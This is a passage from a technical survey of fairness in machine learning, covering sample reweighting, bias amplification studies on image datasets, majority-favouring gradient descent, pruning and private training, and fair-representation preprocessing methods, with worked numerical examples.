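| Logistic-type loss, deletion | 82.3% | 72.1% |

The polynomial loss made the weights effective again, but deletion helped the worst group more, even though it left only 132 photographs. The deletion result is the least certain, with a standard error of 8.6 points. With ordinary weights and the logistic-type loss, early stopping raised average accuracy from 79.3% to 84.9%, higher than the 82.4% for the polynomial loss with weights and no early stopping.

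Zhai and colleagues discuss related methods that adjust the model's scores for each class or group during training. Adding a constant to the scores has the same weakness as weighting, because the constant becomes insignificant as the scores grow, but multiplying them by a constant has a lasting effect.

### Retraining the last layer

The final layer of a neural network is usually a linear model whose inputs are features that the earlier layers have learned. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that the earlier layers may learn useful features even when the network classifies poorly. A network trained on Waterbirds classified 73.8% of the images in its worst group correctly. This rose to 93.7% when the researchers replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey, almost as high as for a network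 trained only on birds against grey. The first network had learned what the birds look like, but its final layer relied too heavily on the background.

One remedy keeps the earlier layers and retrains only the final one, on a small set of records with equal numbers from each combination of group and label. It matched or outperformed the best existing methods on standard tests and needed far less computation. The retraining works considerably better on records the network has not seen before than on its original training data, so the developer has to set some records aside, including some from the rarest combination.

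The method works only if the network has learned useful features for every group. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested the method on medical data and found that it can improve the worst group's accuracy, but the model remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

How the developer balances the data also matters. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) compared deletion, duplication and weighting in an image network and in BERT. With duplication and weighting, worst-group accuracy could collapse during training. Many fairness toolkits use weighting by default, so a developer who uses it with a large network should track each group's accuracy throughout training.

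### Fine-tuned language models

Reweighting training data remains popular for large language models. The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) calls it one of the most prominent tools for improving training data. Developers reweight both individual examples and whole sources of text.

Recent results suggest that weights can still have a clear effect in fine-tuning. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) divides the text in a training corpus into groups, such as standard boilerplate and passages containing the important information, and balances their influence. On one corpus, this scored about 0.95, compared with about 0.905 for a loss-based weighting method that performed much like ordinary fine-tuning. But *Filter-then-Weight* (2026) reports that weights for individual examples improved fine-tuning only when their calculation took into account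 how the optimiser rescales each training step, and were counterproductive otherwise.

The earlier experiments are consistent with this. Fine-tuning is often short, so it may end before the weights' effect fades. A language model also cannot predict every next word with certainty, because the same words can continue differently in different documents, so it still has to trade errors against one another. But the groups in these studies are kinds of text, not people, and neither result shows that weights would equalize a fine-tuned model's decisions about job applicants.

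### Learners that keep responding to weights

The problem does not arise for a learner that cannot fit its training data perfectly. Naive Bayes estimates its probabilities directly from weighted counts, without a long training process during which the effect of the weights could fade. Logistic regression keeps responding to weights if no linear boundary separates the labels, which is normal for datasets such as Census Income that have many more records than features. Vo confirmed this with artificial data that a curved boundary could separate but a straight one could not. After 10,000 epochs, the logistic regression still depended on the weights, while a small neural network did not. For a correctly specified, unpenalized logistic regression that includes the group as a feature, the lasting effect of the weights is the fixed shift in log-odds that Ionescu and colleagues describe.

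A dataset can also be partly separable. Suppose everyone in a rare occupation has a low income. A logistic regression with a separate coefficient for that occupation can keep lowering the coefficient without misclassifying anyone else. Xu and colleagues show that the weights then determine the part of the model fitted to conflicting records, but not the direction of the part that separates the rest.

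For other learners, the effect of weights depends on the settings. A shallow decision tree has leaves that contain both labels, and weights can change which label such a leaf predicts. If a tree keeps splitting until every leaf contains only one label, weights can influence the splits, but they cannot change a leaf's prediction. A nearest-neighbour classifier that uses seven neighbours can weight their votes, but one that uses a single neighbour copies that neighbour's label, whatever its weight.

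If training accuracy is close to 100%, the developer should therefore train a second model without weights and compare the two models' selection rates on held-out records. If the rates are about the same, reweighing has had little effect on the model's decisions, even though the weighted training data are perfectly balanced.

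## Disparities that training adds to the data

A model can treat groups more unequally than its training labels do, which researchers call bias amplification. In the example of the ten job applicants, the labels had a discrimination score of 40 points, but the best model based on job type had a score of 60. If part of a disparity arises during training, a developer cannot see that part in the data beforehand, even if she balances them carefully.

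### Measuring bias amplification

Zhao, Wang and colleagues were the first to measure the effect in image recognition, in *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017). They used imSitu, a collection of photographs labelled with an activity and the person performing it. In the training photographs of cooking, 66% of the cooks were women. When the trained model labelled new photographs from the same collection, it identified 84% of the cooks as women.

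For each activity, they calculated

bias towards women = images with a woman / (images with a woman + images with a man)

and did the same for men. They took the sex that was more common in the training images and measured how much its share grew in the predictions. Averaged over 212 activities, the increase was 5.0 percentage points. In COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, it was 3.6 points over 66 kinds of object. Stronger associations tended to grow more. In imSitu activities where one sex made up at least 70% of the people, the average increase was 7.2 points.

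A model can amplify an association by always choosing the likeliest label. Suppose that 66 of 100 cooks are women and that the model can recognise the cook's sex in half the pictures, correctly identifying 33 women and 17 men. For the other 50 pictures, "woman" is the better guess, so the model labels 83% of all cooks as women. If it guessed "woman" for a random 66% of the unclear pictures, the overall share would stay at 66%, but only 55% of its guesses on those pictures would be right instead of 66%.

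Zhao and colleagues' model predicted both the activity and the person's gender, so it could use either one to guess the other. For a hiring model, only the influence of gender on the outcome matters. *Directional Bias Amplification* (2021) therefore measures the two directions separately. In one of its experiments, removing visual cues to gender from the images raised Zhao and colleagues' measure from 0.010 to 0.019. The measure rose because the model relied more on the task to guess gender, even though gender's influence on the predicted task had fallen.

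Neither measure works on balanced data. The first counts only pairs in which one sex is over-represented in the training images, and balanced data contain no such pairs. The second always comes to zero for a yes-or-no label in an exactly balanced dataset. If a model accepts 10 percentage points more men than the labels do, it also rejects 10 points fewer, and the two changes cancel when the formula adds them. *DPA* (2024) concludes that, in a balanced dataset, no earlier measure could show both the direction of amplification and whether the bias had grown or shrunk. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) notes that one measure for captions can give inconsistent results depending on the software that encodes the sentences.

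### An experiment with balanced photographs

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, avoided this problem by measuring how well someone could guess a person's sex from a model's output. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a small neural network, the attacker, to guess the person's sex from the correct labels of an image, such as "knife" and "oven". Its accuracy is the dataset leakage.
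2. Train another attacker to guess the sex from the outputs of the recognition model. Its accuracy is the model leakage.
3. Corrupt the correct labels at random until they are as inaccurate as the model's predictions, and measure the dataset leakage again.
4. Subtract the result of step 3 from the model leakage. The difference is the bias amplification.

They tested the attackers on equal numbers of men and women, so an accuracy of 50% means that the labels or outputs reveal nothing about sex. Step 3 is necessary because random errors hide information about sex, so an inaccurate model could otherwise seem to reduce bias.

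The recognition models did not have to predict gender. Wang and colleagues trained them on the original images and again after deleting images until each object or activity appeared about equally often with men and with women:

| | COCO, original | COCO, balanced | imSitu, original | imSitu, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images of men | 16,225 | 3,078 | 14,199 | 7,342 |
| Training images of women | 6,601 | 3,078 | 10,102 | 7,342 |
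| Dataset leakage | 67.7% | 53.2% | 68.3% | 54.0% |
| Dataset leakage at the model's accuracy | 60.5% | 52.9% | 56.5% | 53.2% |
| Model leakage | 70.5% | 63.2% | 76.9% | 74.8% |
| Bias amplification (points) | 9.93 | 10.37 | 20.47 | 21.63 |

After balancing, the labels contained almost no information about a person's sex, but the models' outputs still contained some. Balancing did not reduce amplification. It was slightly higher in both collections, but the increases are too small to mean much, since the model leakage for balanced COCO alone has a margin of 1.1 points.

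Balancing reduced model leakage by about 7 points in COCO, roughly as much as it reduced adjusted dataset leakage, but by only 2 points in imSitu. The models also became less accurate because they had fewer images to learn from. Their F1 score fell from 53.8 to 42.9 in COCO and from 40.1 to 33.9 in imSitu.

The result is relevant to reweighing because group is nearly independent of each label in the balanced images, as it is under Kamiran and Calders' weights. Wang and colleagues balanced the data by deleting images, so the fading effect of weights in large networks cannot explain the disparity that remained.

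### Features that nobody labelled

Wang and colleagues suggest that the models used features that correlate with gender but have no label, so nobody could balance them. In their example, if children often appear in pictures of cooking, a model may learn to associate children with cooking. If children also appear more often with women than with men, the model will then predict cooking too often for women.

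Some invented numbers show that this can happen in perfectly balanced data. Suppose there are 200 pictures of women and 200 of men, and half of each show cooking. Children appear in these shares of the pictures:

| | Cooking | Not cooking |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 60% | 30% |
| Men | 40% | 10% |

Of the 140 pictures that include a child, 100 show cooking, as do 100 of the 260 without a child. A model that can use only this feature is therefore most accurate if it predicts cooking for every picture with a child and for no others. It then predicts cooking for 45% of the women and 25% of the men, which gives the predictions a score of 20 points, although the labels have a score of zero.

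Reweighing would give every picture a weight of one, so it would change nothing. Adding the person's sex as a feature would not help either. Among women, 67% of the pictures with a child and 36% of those without one show cooking. Among men, the figures are 80% and 40%, so with a cut-off of 50%, the model would make the same predictions as it does without that feature.

Wang and colleagues did not test whether children or any other particular feature caused the leakage. Their comparison is also weakened by measuring model leakage from the recognition model's real-valued scores but dataset leakage from present-or-absent labels, which contain less information. If a model gives "knife" a score of 0.9 in one picture and 0.6 in another, both count as a knife after the cut-off, but the attacker can use the difference between the scores. Some of the measured amplification may therefore come from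 the format of the outputs. Balancing does not change the format, so this could also be one reason why amplification stayed about the same.

Leakage and discrimination scores measure different things. An attacker can infer sex from a model's scores if the model is systematically less confident about one sex, even when both sexes receive each label equally often. Wang and colleagues' results show that balancing the labels left information about sex in the scores, but they do not show how large the gap in decisions was.

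### Training a network to hide sex

To reduce leakage, Wang and colleagues changed the training. They added a critic, a second network that tries to guess the person's sex from one of the recognition model's internal layers. The two networks train against each other. The critic minimises its own error, while the recognition model minimises

recognition loss − λ × critic's loss

where λ sets how strongly the model tries to make the critic fail. Researchers call this adversarial training. The method needs the sex of the people in the training images, but not in new ones.

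The critic worked best on the last convolutional layer, where the network has already combined simple visual patterns into more complex ones:

| Training | COCO: amplification | COCO: F1 | imSitu: amplification | imSitu: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 9.93 | 53.8 | 20.47 | 40.1 |
| Original images, with critic | 4.57 | 52.5 | 6.63 | 37.9 |
| Balanced images | 10.37 | 42.9 | 21.63 | 33.9 |
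| Balanced images, with critic | 2.51 | 39.0 | 4.64 | 30.4 |

On the original images, the critic removed 54% of the amplification in COCO and 68% in imSitu, with a small loss of accuracy. Cruder changes to the images worked less well. Blacking out faces only lowered amplification in COCO to 9.29. Blacking out a box around each person lowered it to 5.29, but the F1 score fell to 41.8 because the boxes also covered objects.

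Wang and colleagues also tested an earlier correction by Zhao and colleagues, which adjusts a model's predictions so that the share of women in each activity stays close to the share in the training data. Zhao and colleagues had reported that the correction cut their measure of amplification by 40.5% in imSitu and 47.5% in COCO. But by the leakage measure, amplification in COCO rose slightly, from 12.85 to 13.15.

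The critic may also be less successful than it looks. Measured leakage depends on how good the attacker is, so Wang and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds. They tried attackers of several sizes on the original COCO model and got similar results, between 68.8% and 71.0% when the attackers had all the training data. They do not report the same check for the models trained with a critic.

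### How gradient descent favours the majority

Training can also neglect a small group because its records have little influence. Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, analyse this by splitting the training loss into two parts:

L(θ) = L₁(θ) + L₀(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and L₁ and L₀ are the majority's and minority's contributions to the average loss L. Gradient descent settles where the slope of L is zero. Bachoc and colleagues call such a point representative, because it depends on both groups. They call a point where the slope of L₁ alone is zero stereotypical, because the minority has no influence on it.

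If the minority's loss is small and smooth enough, every representative solution has a stereotypical one close by, at a distance of at most

4τ/δ

where τ is an upper limit on the slope and curvature of the minority's loss, and δ is a lower limit on the curvature of the majority's loss near its own flat points. At a stereotypical solution, the majority exerts no pull, and the minority's pull is at most τ. As the parameters move away, the majority's resistance grows by about δ per unit of distance, so the two forces balance after roughly τ/δ. The factor of 4 allows for losses with a less regular shape.

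The same assumptions imply that, for most of training, the model learns mainly about the majority. A small step that lowers the total loss also lowers the majority's loss, except in small regions within a distance of 2τ/δ of the majority's flat points. Only there can a step that lowers the total loss reduce the minority's loss at the majority's expense.

Bachoc and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has a single parameter x. Suppose that x = 0 is best for the majority and x = 1 is best for the minority, whose loss counts for 1% as much:

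L = x²/2 + 0.01(x − 1)²/2

The lowest point is at x = 0.0099. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a start at x = −2, gradient descent takes about 520 steps to reach the stereotypical solution at 0. It then takes about 450 more to cover 99% of the remaining 0.0099, because the slope there is so small.

Even after training converges, the solution is far from the minority's ideal value of 1, and more training would not change that. Longer training helps only if the model is flexible enough to fit both groups, as large networks often are.

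In one experiment, Bachoc and colleagues trained a network on images, about 3% of them from the minority. They deliberately gave it an unfavourable start by training it on the majority alone before continuing with all the images. The network then took another 469 epochs on average to reach the representative solution, although its parameters changed by only 0.6% of their overall size. In a related experiment, a network took about 600 epochs to classify 99% of the minority correctly from such a start, and 140 from a random one. A developer who stopped training when overall accuracy reached 99% would have finished after 100 epochs.

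They also measured the delay in ordinary training. In CIFAR-10, they reduced one of the ten kinds of image from 5,000 training images and kept 5,000 of each of the others. The table shows how much longer a network had to train before it classified 90% of the rare images correctly, compared with the time it took to reach 90% overall:

| Network | Parameters | 50 rare images | 500 | 1,500 | 4,000 |
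|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 0.5 million | 450% | 275% | 166% | 0% |
| ResNet18 | 11 million | 292% | 164% | 113% | 0% |
| ResNet50 | 25 million | 157% | 86% | 68% | 0% |
| ResNet101 | 42 million | 145% | 90% | 64% | 0% |

In the Census Income dataset, the minority group was high-earning women, who made up 3% of the training set. A neural network for tabular data needed 416% more training to reach 90% accuracy for this group than to reach 90% accuracy overall.

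These are mostly accuracies on the training data. A network that eventually classifies the rare images correctly may have memorised them, as the large networks did with photos of blond men in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments. Longer training therefore does not guarantee fairer decisions about new people. Bachoc and colleagues themselves warn about spurious correlations in large models.

They studied data without resampling or reweighting, so their experiments do not test Kamiran and Calders' method. The formula L = L₁ + L₀ suggests that the method's weights do not help when the minority is a whole group, such as people of one ethnicity, because they leave the group's total weight unchanged. The weights can help when the minority is one combination of group and label, such as high-earning women. These women get a weight of about 2.2, which raises their share of the total weight from 3% to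 about 7%. That would increase their influence on the parameters, but they would still be a small minority.

### Weak features and the choice of training method

*Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) measures bias amplification as the share of cases for which a model predicts a label minus the share that have that label. The paper distinguishes between amplification that comes with the most accurate model and amplification that the training method adds.

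The first kind occurs when the features are not very informative. Suppose that 75% of cases are positive and that the only feature is a test on which positive cases score half a standard deviation higher on average. The most accurate model then predicts "positive" for about 99% of cases, and lowering this share toward 75% makes the predictions less accurate. When both labels are equally common, the most accurate model for data of this kind does not overpredict either one.

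The second kind can occur even then. Leino and colleagues generated data in which half the cases had each label. Each label had one strong feature pointing to it, and 1,000 weak features all pointed to the same label. Gradient descent gave the weak features too much influence. The excess for each feature was small, but together they made the model predict that label for about 74% of cases, 24.1 percentage points too often. In related simulations, the skew shrank as the training data grew, because the coefficients came closer to their correct values.

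The training method also affected the skew. On data of the same type, logistic regression had a larger skew when trained with stochastic gradient descent than with L-BFGS, a method that also uses the curvature of the loss. A support vector machine (a learner that looks for a boundary with a wide margin) showed little skew when trained with its usual algorithm, but about as much as logistic regression when trained with stochastic gradient descent. Because the data were the same, they cannot explain these differences.

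Leino and colleagues reduced the skew by keeping only the most influential features, and in some cases this also made the model more accurate. In a network that predicted whether a celebrity's photograph was labeled "attractive", the skew fell from 7.7 points to 0.2, while accuracy rose from 79.6% to 79.9%. On medical data about prostate cancer, the skew fell from 47.3 points to 10.0, and accuracy rose from 52.7% to 90.2%.

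These figures describe a skew between labels rather than between groups. The skew would become a disparity between groups if the weak features were more common in one group, even if each group had equal numbers of favourable and unfavourable labels.

### One model for two groups

Equally large groups can also have unequal influence on a shared model. Suppose there are two groups of the same size and one feature x that averages zero in both. The correct prediction is x for group A and 3x for group B, so the average outcome is zero in each group. The variance of x is 1 in group A and 4 in group B. If one linear model must serve both, the slope that minimises the average squared error is

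(1 × 1 + 4 × 3) / (1 + 4) = 2.6

The mean squared error is 1 × 1.6² = 2.56 for group A and 4 × 0.4² = 0.64 for group B. With unlimited data, separate models would have no error for either group. The shared model fits group B better because that group's features vary more, and the same error in the slope produces a larger squared error when x is large.

*An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) studies this kind of disparity when data are limited. It defines amplification as the gap in test error between the groups under a shared model, divided by the gap under separate models. A value above 1 means training on both groups together widens the gap. The theory covers ridge regression, which is linear regression with an L2 penalty, and a simplified neural network of variable size.

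They found that amplification can occur even when the groups are the same size and the data contain no spurious correlations. In one set of simulations with three features for every four records, models with more parameters than training records generally amplified the gap, and models with fewer generally reduced it. Strong regularisation or a short training time kept the ratio near 1. The most suitable regularisation strength or training time therefore depends on model size.

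Training on both groups together can also help the group with worse data. Subramonian and colleagues coloured images of handwritten digits red or green at random, then flipped 5% of the training labels for red digits and 25% for green ones. When they trained a separate network for each colour, the error rates were very different, because the green digits had much noisier labels. A single network trained on both colours had similar error rates for each, because what it learned from the red digits also applied to the green ones.

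### Model size and training time

In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022), Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues tested many of these factors in image classifiers. They created two artificial groups by inverting the colours of some images. In one setting, they inverted 20% of the positive images and 80% of the negative ones. Inversion therefore predicted the label but had no other connection to it, and networks could recognise inversion almost perfectly.

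The smallest and largest networks amplified this association more than those in between. Hall and colleagues suggest that a small network relies on inversion because it is easy to detect, while a large one can use both inversion and the content of the image to become more confident. Amplification was lowest with an L2 penalty of 0.00052, but accuracy was highest with a weaker penalty of 0.00019.

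Amplification was strongest early in training. The networks quickly learned to classify the images that fitted the association and only slowly learned the others. Amplification then declined as they learned to recognise the content, and rose slightly at the end. When the researchers swapped the roles, so that the network predicted inversion and the content defined the group, early training weakened the association instead. In another experiment, they blended two images, one for the group and one for the label. The networks generally amplified the association when the group image was more visible and weakened it when the label image was more visible.

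Amplification is therefore a particular risk where the sensitive attribute has strong proxies, as sex does in Census Income, and training for the same length of time can have opposite effects in different tasks.

These studies seem to give conflicting advice because they measured different things. Bachoc and colleagues recommend larger networks and longer training, but they mostly measured how soon a network fits a minority's training records. The other two studies measured predictions on new data, which matter more for fairness. Large models had more amplification in many of Subramonian and colleagues' simulations, and Hall and colleagues found the least amplification in medium-sized networks. Hall and colleagues recommend choosing the model size, penalty and training time by measuring amplification on held-out records, much as developers already do for accuracy, though this measurement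 again requires the sensitive attribute.

### Pruning and private training

Later changes to a model can also affect groups differently. Developers often prune a network to reduce the computation it needs, typically by deleting the parameters with the smallest absolute values. A parameter can be small because it has little effect on the predictions for anyone, or because it has a large effect on the predictions for only a few people.

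Suppose a ridge regression has two features that never occur together. One applies to 50% of people and raises the outcome by 3. The other applies to 2% and raises it by 5. With a penalty of 0.02 times the sum of the squared coefficients, the estimates are

0.5 × 3 / (0.5 + 0.02) = 2.88

0.02 × 5 / (0.02 + 0.02) = 2.5

The rarer feature has the larger effect but the smaller coefficient, so pruning deletes it first. The error for people with that feature doubles from 2.5 to 5, while the average error across everyone rises by only 0.05.

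Differentially private training limits how much a finished model can reveal about any one person. The usual method caps how much each record can change the parameters at each step, and adds random noise. Hooker's *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* identifies differentially private training and the length of training as choices that can affect accuracy for groups with few records.

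The cap alone can cause a disparity. Suppose a model predicts the same number for everybody, and the correct value is 0 for 900 people and 10 for the other 100. Ordinary training with squared error settles on the average, 1, where each of the 900 pulls the prediction down with a strength of 1 and each of the 100 pulls it up with a strength of 9. With a cap of 1 on each pull, the prediction settles at about 0.11, because 900 × 0.11 balances 100 × 1. The minority's error grows from 9 to 9.89.

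The cap can also cancel reweighing. If a record's influence is already above the cap, multiplying it by a weight of 2.2 has no effect, because the cap cuts it back to the same limit. The developer could apply the weights after the cap, but a single record could then have more influence, and the same level of privacy would require more noise.

### A data problem or an algorithm problem

Researchers disagree about whether disparities like these come from the data or from the algorithm. The dispute became public in June 2020, when an image-sharpening program turned a blurred picture of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, replied that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He argued that the program had learned mostly from pictures of white people, and that the same program trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look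 African.

In a 2021 article, Hooker called it a myth that models are impartial and merely reflect their data. She argued that developers can reduce harm by designing models better, and that this can take less effort than collecting comprehensive data. Real data are messy, and nobody can anticipate every feature that might cause a disparity.

In *Fuck the Algorithm*, Stinson (2022) argues that algorithms themselves can be biased. One of her examples is k-means, a standard method for dividing data into clusters. It places a fixed number of centres so that the total distance from each point to its nearest centre is as small as possible. If the data consist of a large, spread-out group and a small group some distance away, k-means with two centres may place both of them in the large group. A small change to what the method minimises gives each group its own centre on the same data, which contain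 no errors or prejudiced labels.

Stinson's other example is alphabetical order, which school boards in the Toronto area used in 2020 to assign pupils to online classes. The boards had not hired enough teachers, so pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two weeks longer for lessons. The surnames were accurate, so there was nothing in the data to correct. The same rule was harmless for other purposes, such as dividing people between registration desks.

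She also separates the question of where a disparity arises from that of who is responsible for it. A developer may be negligent in using a dataset that somebody else collected, or blameless for an effect of the algorithm that nobody could have foreseen. The dispute is heated largely because people treat the two questions as one.

LeCun's argument shows that changing the data can change a disparity, but not that the data are its only cause. A model also does not always reproduce the bias in its data. *Bias In, Bias Out?* describes an algorithm that learns to predict performance from employees hired by managers who discriminate against African American applicants. The algorithm would recommend more African American applicants than if the managers had been fair, because those hired despite the discrimination tend to perform better.

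Wang and colleagues removed the imbalance between labels and gender, but the amplification remained, so that imbalance was not the whole problem. Someone who blames the data can reply that the images were still unbalanced in ways nobody had labelled. This is correct in the cooking example, because the gap of 20 points would disappear if children were equally common in pictures of men and women with the same label. Hall and colleagues' result with artificial groups is also consistent with this reply. When they inverted images at random, the groups had no connection to the content of the images, and the networks showed no amplification, although their measure would have been near zero in balanced data anyway. But the reply offers little practical help, because developers cannot balance features they have not identified.

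The algorithm matters, because the critic reduced amplification by more than half on the same unbalanced images. But amplification was lowest when the critic was combined with balanced images. A learner can only use a connection between group and label that exists in its training data, and how much it uses that connection depends on its design.

It therefore makes little sense to ask how much of a disparity comes from the data and how much from the algorithm. In the cooking example, the whole 20-point gap disappears if children are equally common with men and women. It also disappears, with the same data, if the model is given each person's sex and predicts cooking at random with the correct probability, because these probabilities average 50% for both sexes. Since either change is enough to remove the whole gap, there is no unique way to divide it between the data and the algorithm.

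## Whether any change to the data can bind every learning algorithm

An organisation that prepares data for others cannot choose which learning algorithm they use, so it needs a guarantee that holds for every algorithm. Reweighing, resampling and relabelling cannot provide this guarantee, because they leave people's features unchanged. Transforming the features can provide it, but only for demographic parity and only in a population like the one the developer had data on.

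### Unchanged features leave every classifier available

If the features X are not independent of S, some set B of feature values is more common in the favoured group than in the deprived group. A classifier that accepts exactly the people whose features are in B then has a positive discrimination score. Reweighing, resampling and relabelling change only the training records, not the people the model will assess, so this classifier keeps its score. A learner that returns it regardless of the training data will discriminate as much after the processing as before.

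The largest score that any classifier can reach is

D(X) = the maximum over all sets B of P(X in B | favoured) − P(X in B | deprived)

Statisticians call this the total variation distance between the groups. When job type is the only feature, the earlier model that accepts every applicant for a board or healthcare job reaches this maximum for the ten job applicants. D(X) is therefore 60 points, whatever weights or labels the developer assigns.

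A learner that ignores its training data is artificial, but some ordinary software ignores or undoes part of the preprocessing. TabPFN-3.5 cannot use weights, and a cleaning step that deletes duplicate records removes the copies that resampling adds. The one-test decision tree described earlier worked correctly and was trained on balanced data, yet it still had a gap of 40 points.

This proof rules out a guarantee that covers every learner, but it does not show that a particular learner will discriminate. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) separates these questions by who uses the data. If the user is malicious, every classifier that the data allow must be fair, but if the user only wants accuracy, only the most accurate classifiers need to be fair. Kamiran and Calders' methods are meant for the second kind of user, and even then they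 can leave a gap, as the pass-or-fail test showed.

### Features that are independent of the group

Now suppose that the developer replaces X with a transformed version Z, called a representation, that is independent of S. Let h be any classifier that uses only Z, and let H be the set of values that it accepts. Then

P(h(Z) = + | S = s) = P(Z in H | S = s) = P(Z in H)

The last expression does not depend on s, so both groups have the same selection rate and the discrimination score is zero. The proof makes no assumption about how h was trained, so it covers biased labels, any cut-off and a user who wants to discriminate. Suppression is a crude version of the same idea, since it deletes columns until the rest reveal less about S.

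If Z is only nearly independent of S, no classifier on Z can have a score above D(Z). *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) uses the more general result that processing Z further cannot add information about the group.

Pre-processing can therefore remove discrimination caused by the learner when fairness means demographic parity, but only if the model receives nothing except Z, both in training and when it makes decisions. Somebody has to transform every new applicant's features, or the deployment gap described earlier returns. If the model also receives S, it can treat the groups differently again.

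### Repairing one feature

Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, give a simple way to make a numerical feature independent of S. Their method ranks people within their own group and gives everyone at the same rank the same new value. With two groups, this is the midpoint between the two original values. Here it is applied to the years of experience of four men and four women:

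| Rank within group | Man | Woman | Repaired value for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Third | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Second | 14 | 8 | 11 |
| Highest | 18 | 14 | 16 |

An employer who requires at least ten years of experience accepts three men and one woman before the repair, and two of each afterwards. Any other rule based on the repaired value also treats the groups equally, because one man and one woman share each value. The repair keeps the order within each group, so the most experienced people in each group still come first.

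The repair uses S for every decision, even though S is not an input to the model. It changes 14 years of experience to 11 for a man and to 16 for a woman. The method therefore moves the dependence on sex, which Kamiran and Calders wanted to avoid, from the model to the transformation.

Feldman and colleagues repair features one at a time, which is not enough when a model uses features in combination. Suppose that half the men are strong in both maths and writing and the other half in neither, while every woman is strong in exactly one, with equal numbers in each. Each strength is equally common among men and women, so the repair changes nothing. A model that requires both strengths then accepts half the men and none of the women. A repair can bind every learner only if it makes the features jointly independent of S.

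The loss of accuracy varied widely in Feldman and colleagues' experiments. With a support vector machine, full repair for sex on Census Income lowered balanced accuracy from about 74% to 72%. On German Credit, full repair for age lowered it from about 72% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. The loss on Census Income was small partly because the 74% was measured after Feldman and colleagues had removed attributes without a natural order, such as occupation, since the method needs ordered values.

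A developer can also repair a feature partially, for example by moving the man with 18 years halfway to his repaired value, to 17. This usually preserves more accuracy but gives up the guarantee. In some tests, partial repair produced a higher selection rate for the minority than for the majority.

### Learned prototypes

Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, transform all the features together. Their method places a fixed number of prototypes, which are typical points among the records, and gives each person a probability of belonging to each one. The closer the prototype, the higher the probability. Training chooses the prototypes by minimising a weighted sum of three quantities:

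- the difference between the groups' average probabilities, added up over all prototypes
- the error when reconstructing people's original features from their probabilities
- the error when predicting their labels

They write that the result can be used "to turn any classification algorithm into a fair classifier". They prove only that if both groups have the same average probability for every prototype, any weighted sum of these probabilities also has the same average in both groups. This covers the linear predictions in their own model but not decisions with a cut-off, because groups with equal average probabilities can still have different selection rates, as in the earlier example.

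The guarantee would cover every learner if the developer drew one prototype at random for each person and gave the model only that prototype. Each prototype would then be equally common in both groups. But two people with identical features could receive different prototypes and therefore different decisions.

A representation can also achieve parity by becoming useless. When Oldfield and colleagues applied this method to German Credit, all 1,000 processed labels were favourable. On COMPAS, the number of positive labels fell from 2,795 to 161. They also concluded that Feldman and colleagues' repair did little for fairness, but they measured fairness only from the labels, which that repair does not change.

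### Optimised records

Calmon, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Optimized Data Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*, randomly change features and labels. They choose the probabilities of these changes by optimisation, keeping the overall distribution of features and labels as close as possible to the original while requiring nearly equal label rates across groups and limiting how much any person's record is likely to change.

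Without the limit on individual changes, the program could replace each person's record with that of a randomly chosen person. The overall distribution would stay the same and the groups would have equal label rates, but decisions would be unrelated to the people they affected.

They tested the method on about 5,000 COMPAS records, with a heavy penalty for changing anyone's label to "reoffended". The recorded reoffending rate fell from 59.3% to 40.4% for Black men and from 43.0% to 40.4% for white men. It stayed at 39.3% for Black women and 36.7% for white women.

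These rates are measured in the transformed labels. The program does not require the transformed features to be independent of S, so a learner can still use them to separate the groups. Calmon and colleagues therefore assume that the model closely reproduces the probabilities in the transformed data. If the model cannot use S, they also need the transformed label to be independent of S among people with the same transformed features. This extra condition makes the optimisation much harder, because the program may then return a suboptimal solution. The method offers more control than reweighing, but its guarantee still depends on the learner.

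### Checking independence with limited data

Developers can test a representation by trying to predict S from it. Feldman and colleagues relate this test to the US "80% rule" for employment, under which one group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the other's. Suppose a model breaks the rule in men's favor by selecting 40% of women and more than 50% of men. Someone who guesses "man" for every accepted person and "woman" for every rejected one is wrong about 40% of the women and less than 50% of the men, so the average of the two error rates is below 45%. If no classifier can guess sex from the representation with an average error below 45%, no model that uses the representation and selects 40% of women can break the rule in men's favor.

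The test becomes less useful when few people are selected. For a model that selects 1% of women, the threshold is 49.9%, which is almost impossible to distinguish from guessing. Near-independence limits the difference between selection rates but not their ratio, so if D(Z) is 2 points, a model can still select 2% of men and no women.

The test also requires the best possible classifier, because when one classifier fails to predict S, another might succeed. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) points out that a high average error for a given classifier does not rule out a large disparity. Many methods train a representation against a critic that is trained to predict S, as Wang and colleagues did with images. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) warns that users with more powerful models may recover information about S that the critic missed.

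*Learning Fair Representations via an Adversarial Framework* (2019) brings the groups' distributions closer together instead of relying on a critic's predictions. Its guarantee covers only models that satisfy a Lipschitz condition, which limits how much the output can change when the input changes slightly. A cut-off does not satisfy this condition. If every man has a value of 0.501 and every woman 0.499, the groups are very close, but a cut-off of 0.5 separates them completely.

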